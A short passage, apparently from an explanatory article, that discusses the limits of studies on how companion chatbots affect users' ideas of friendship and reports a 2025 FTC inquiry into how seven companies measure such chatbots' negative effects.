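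This comes closer to the Larch study because it follows the same people over time. But everyone in it used Claude, and fewer than a third answered twice.

No developer is publicly known to measure whether its users' criteria for friendship change, or to compare those criteria with a holdout group's. Companies may do more than they publish. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of their companion chatbots before and after release.
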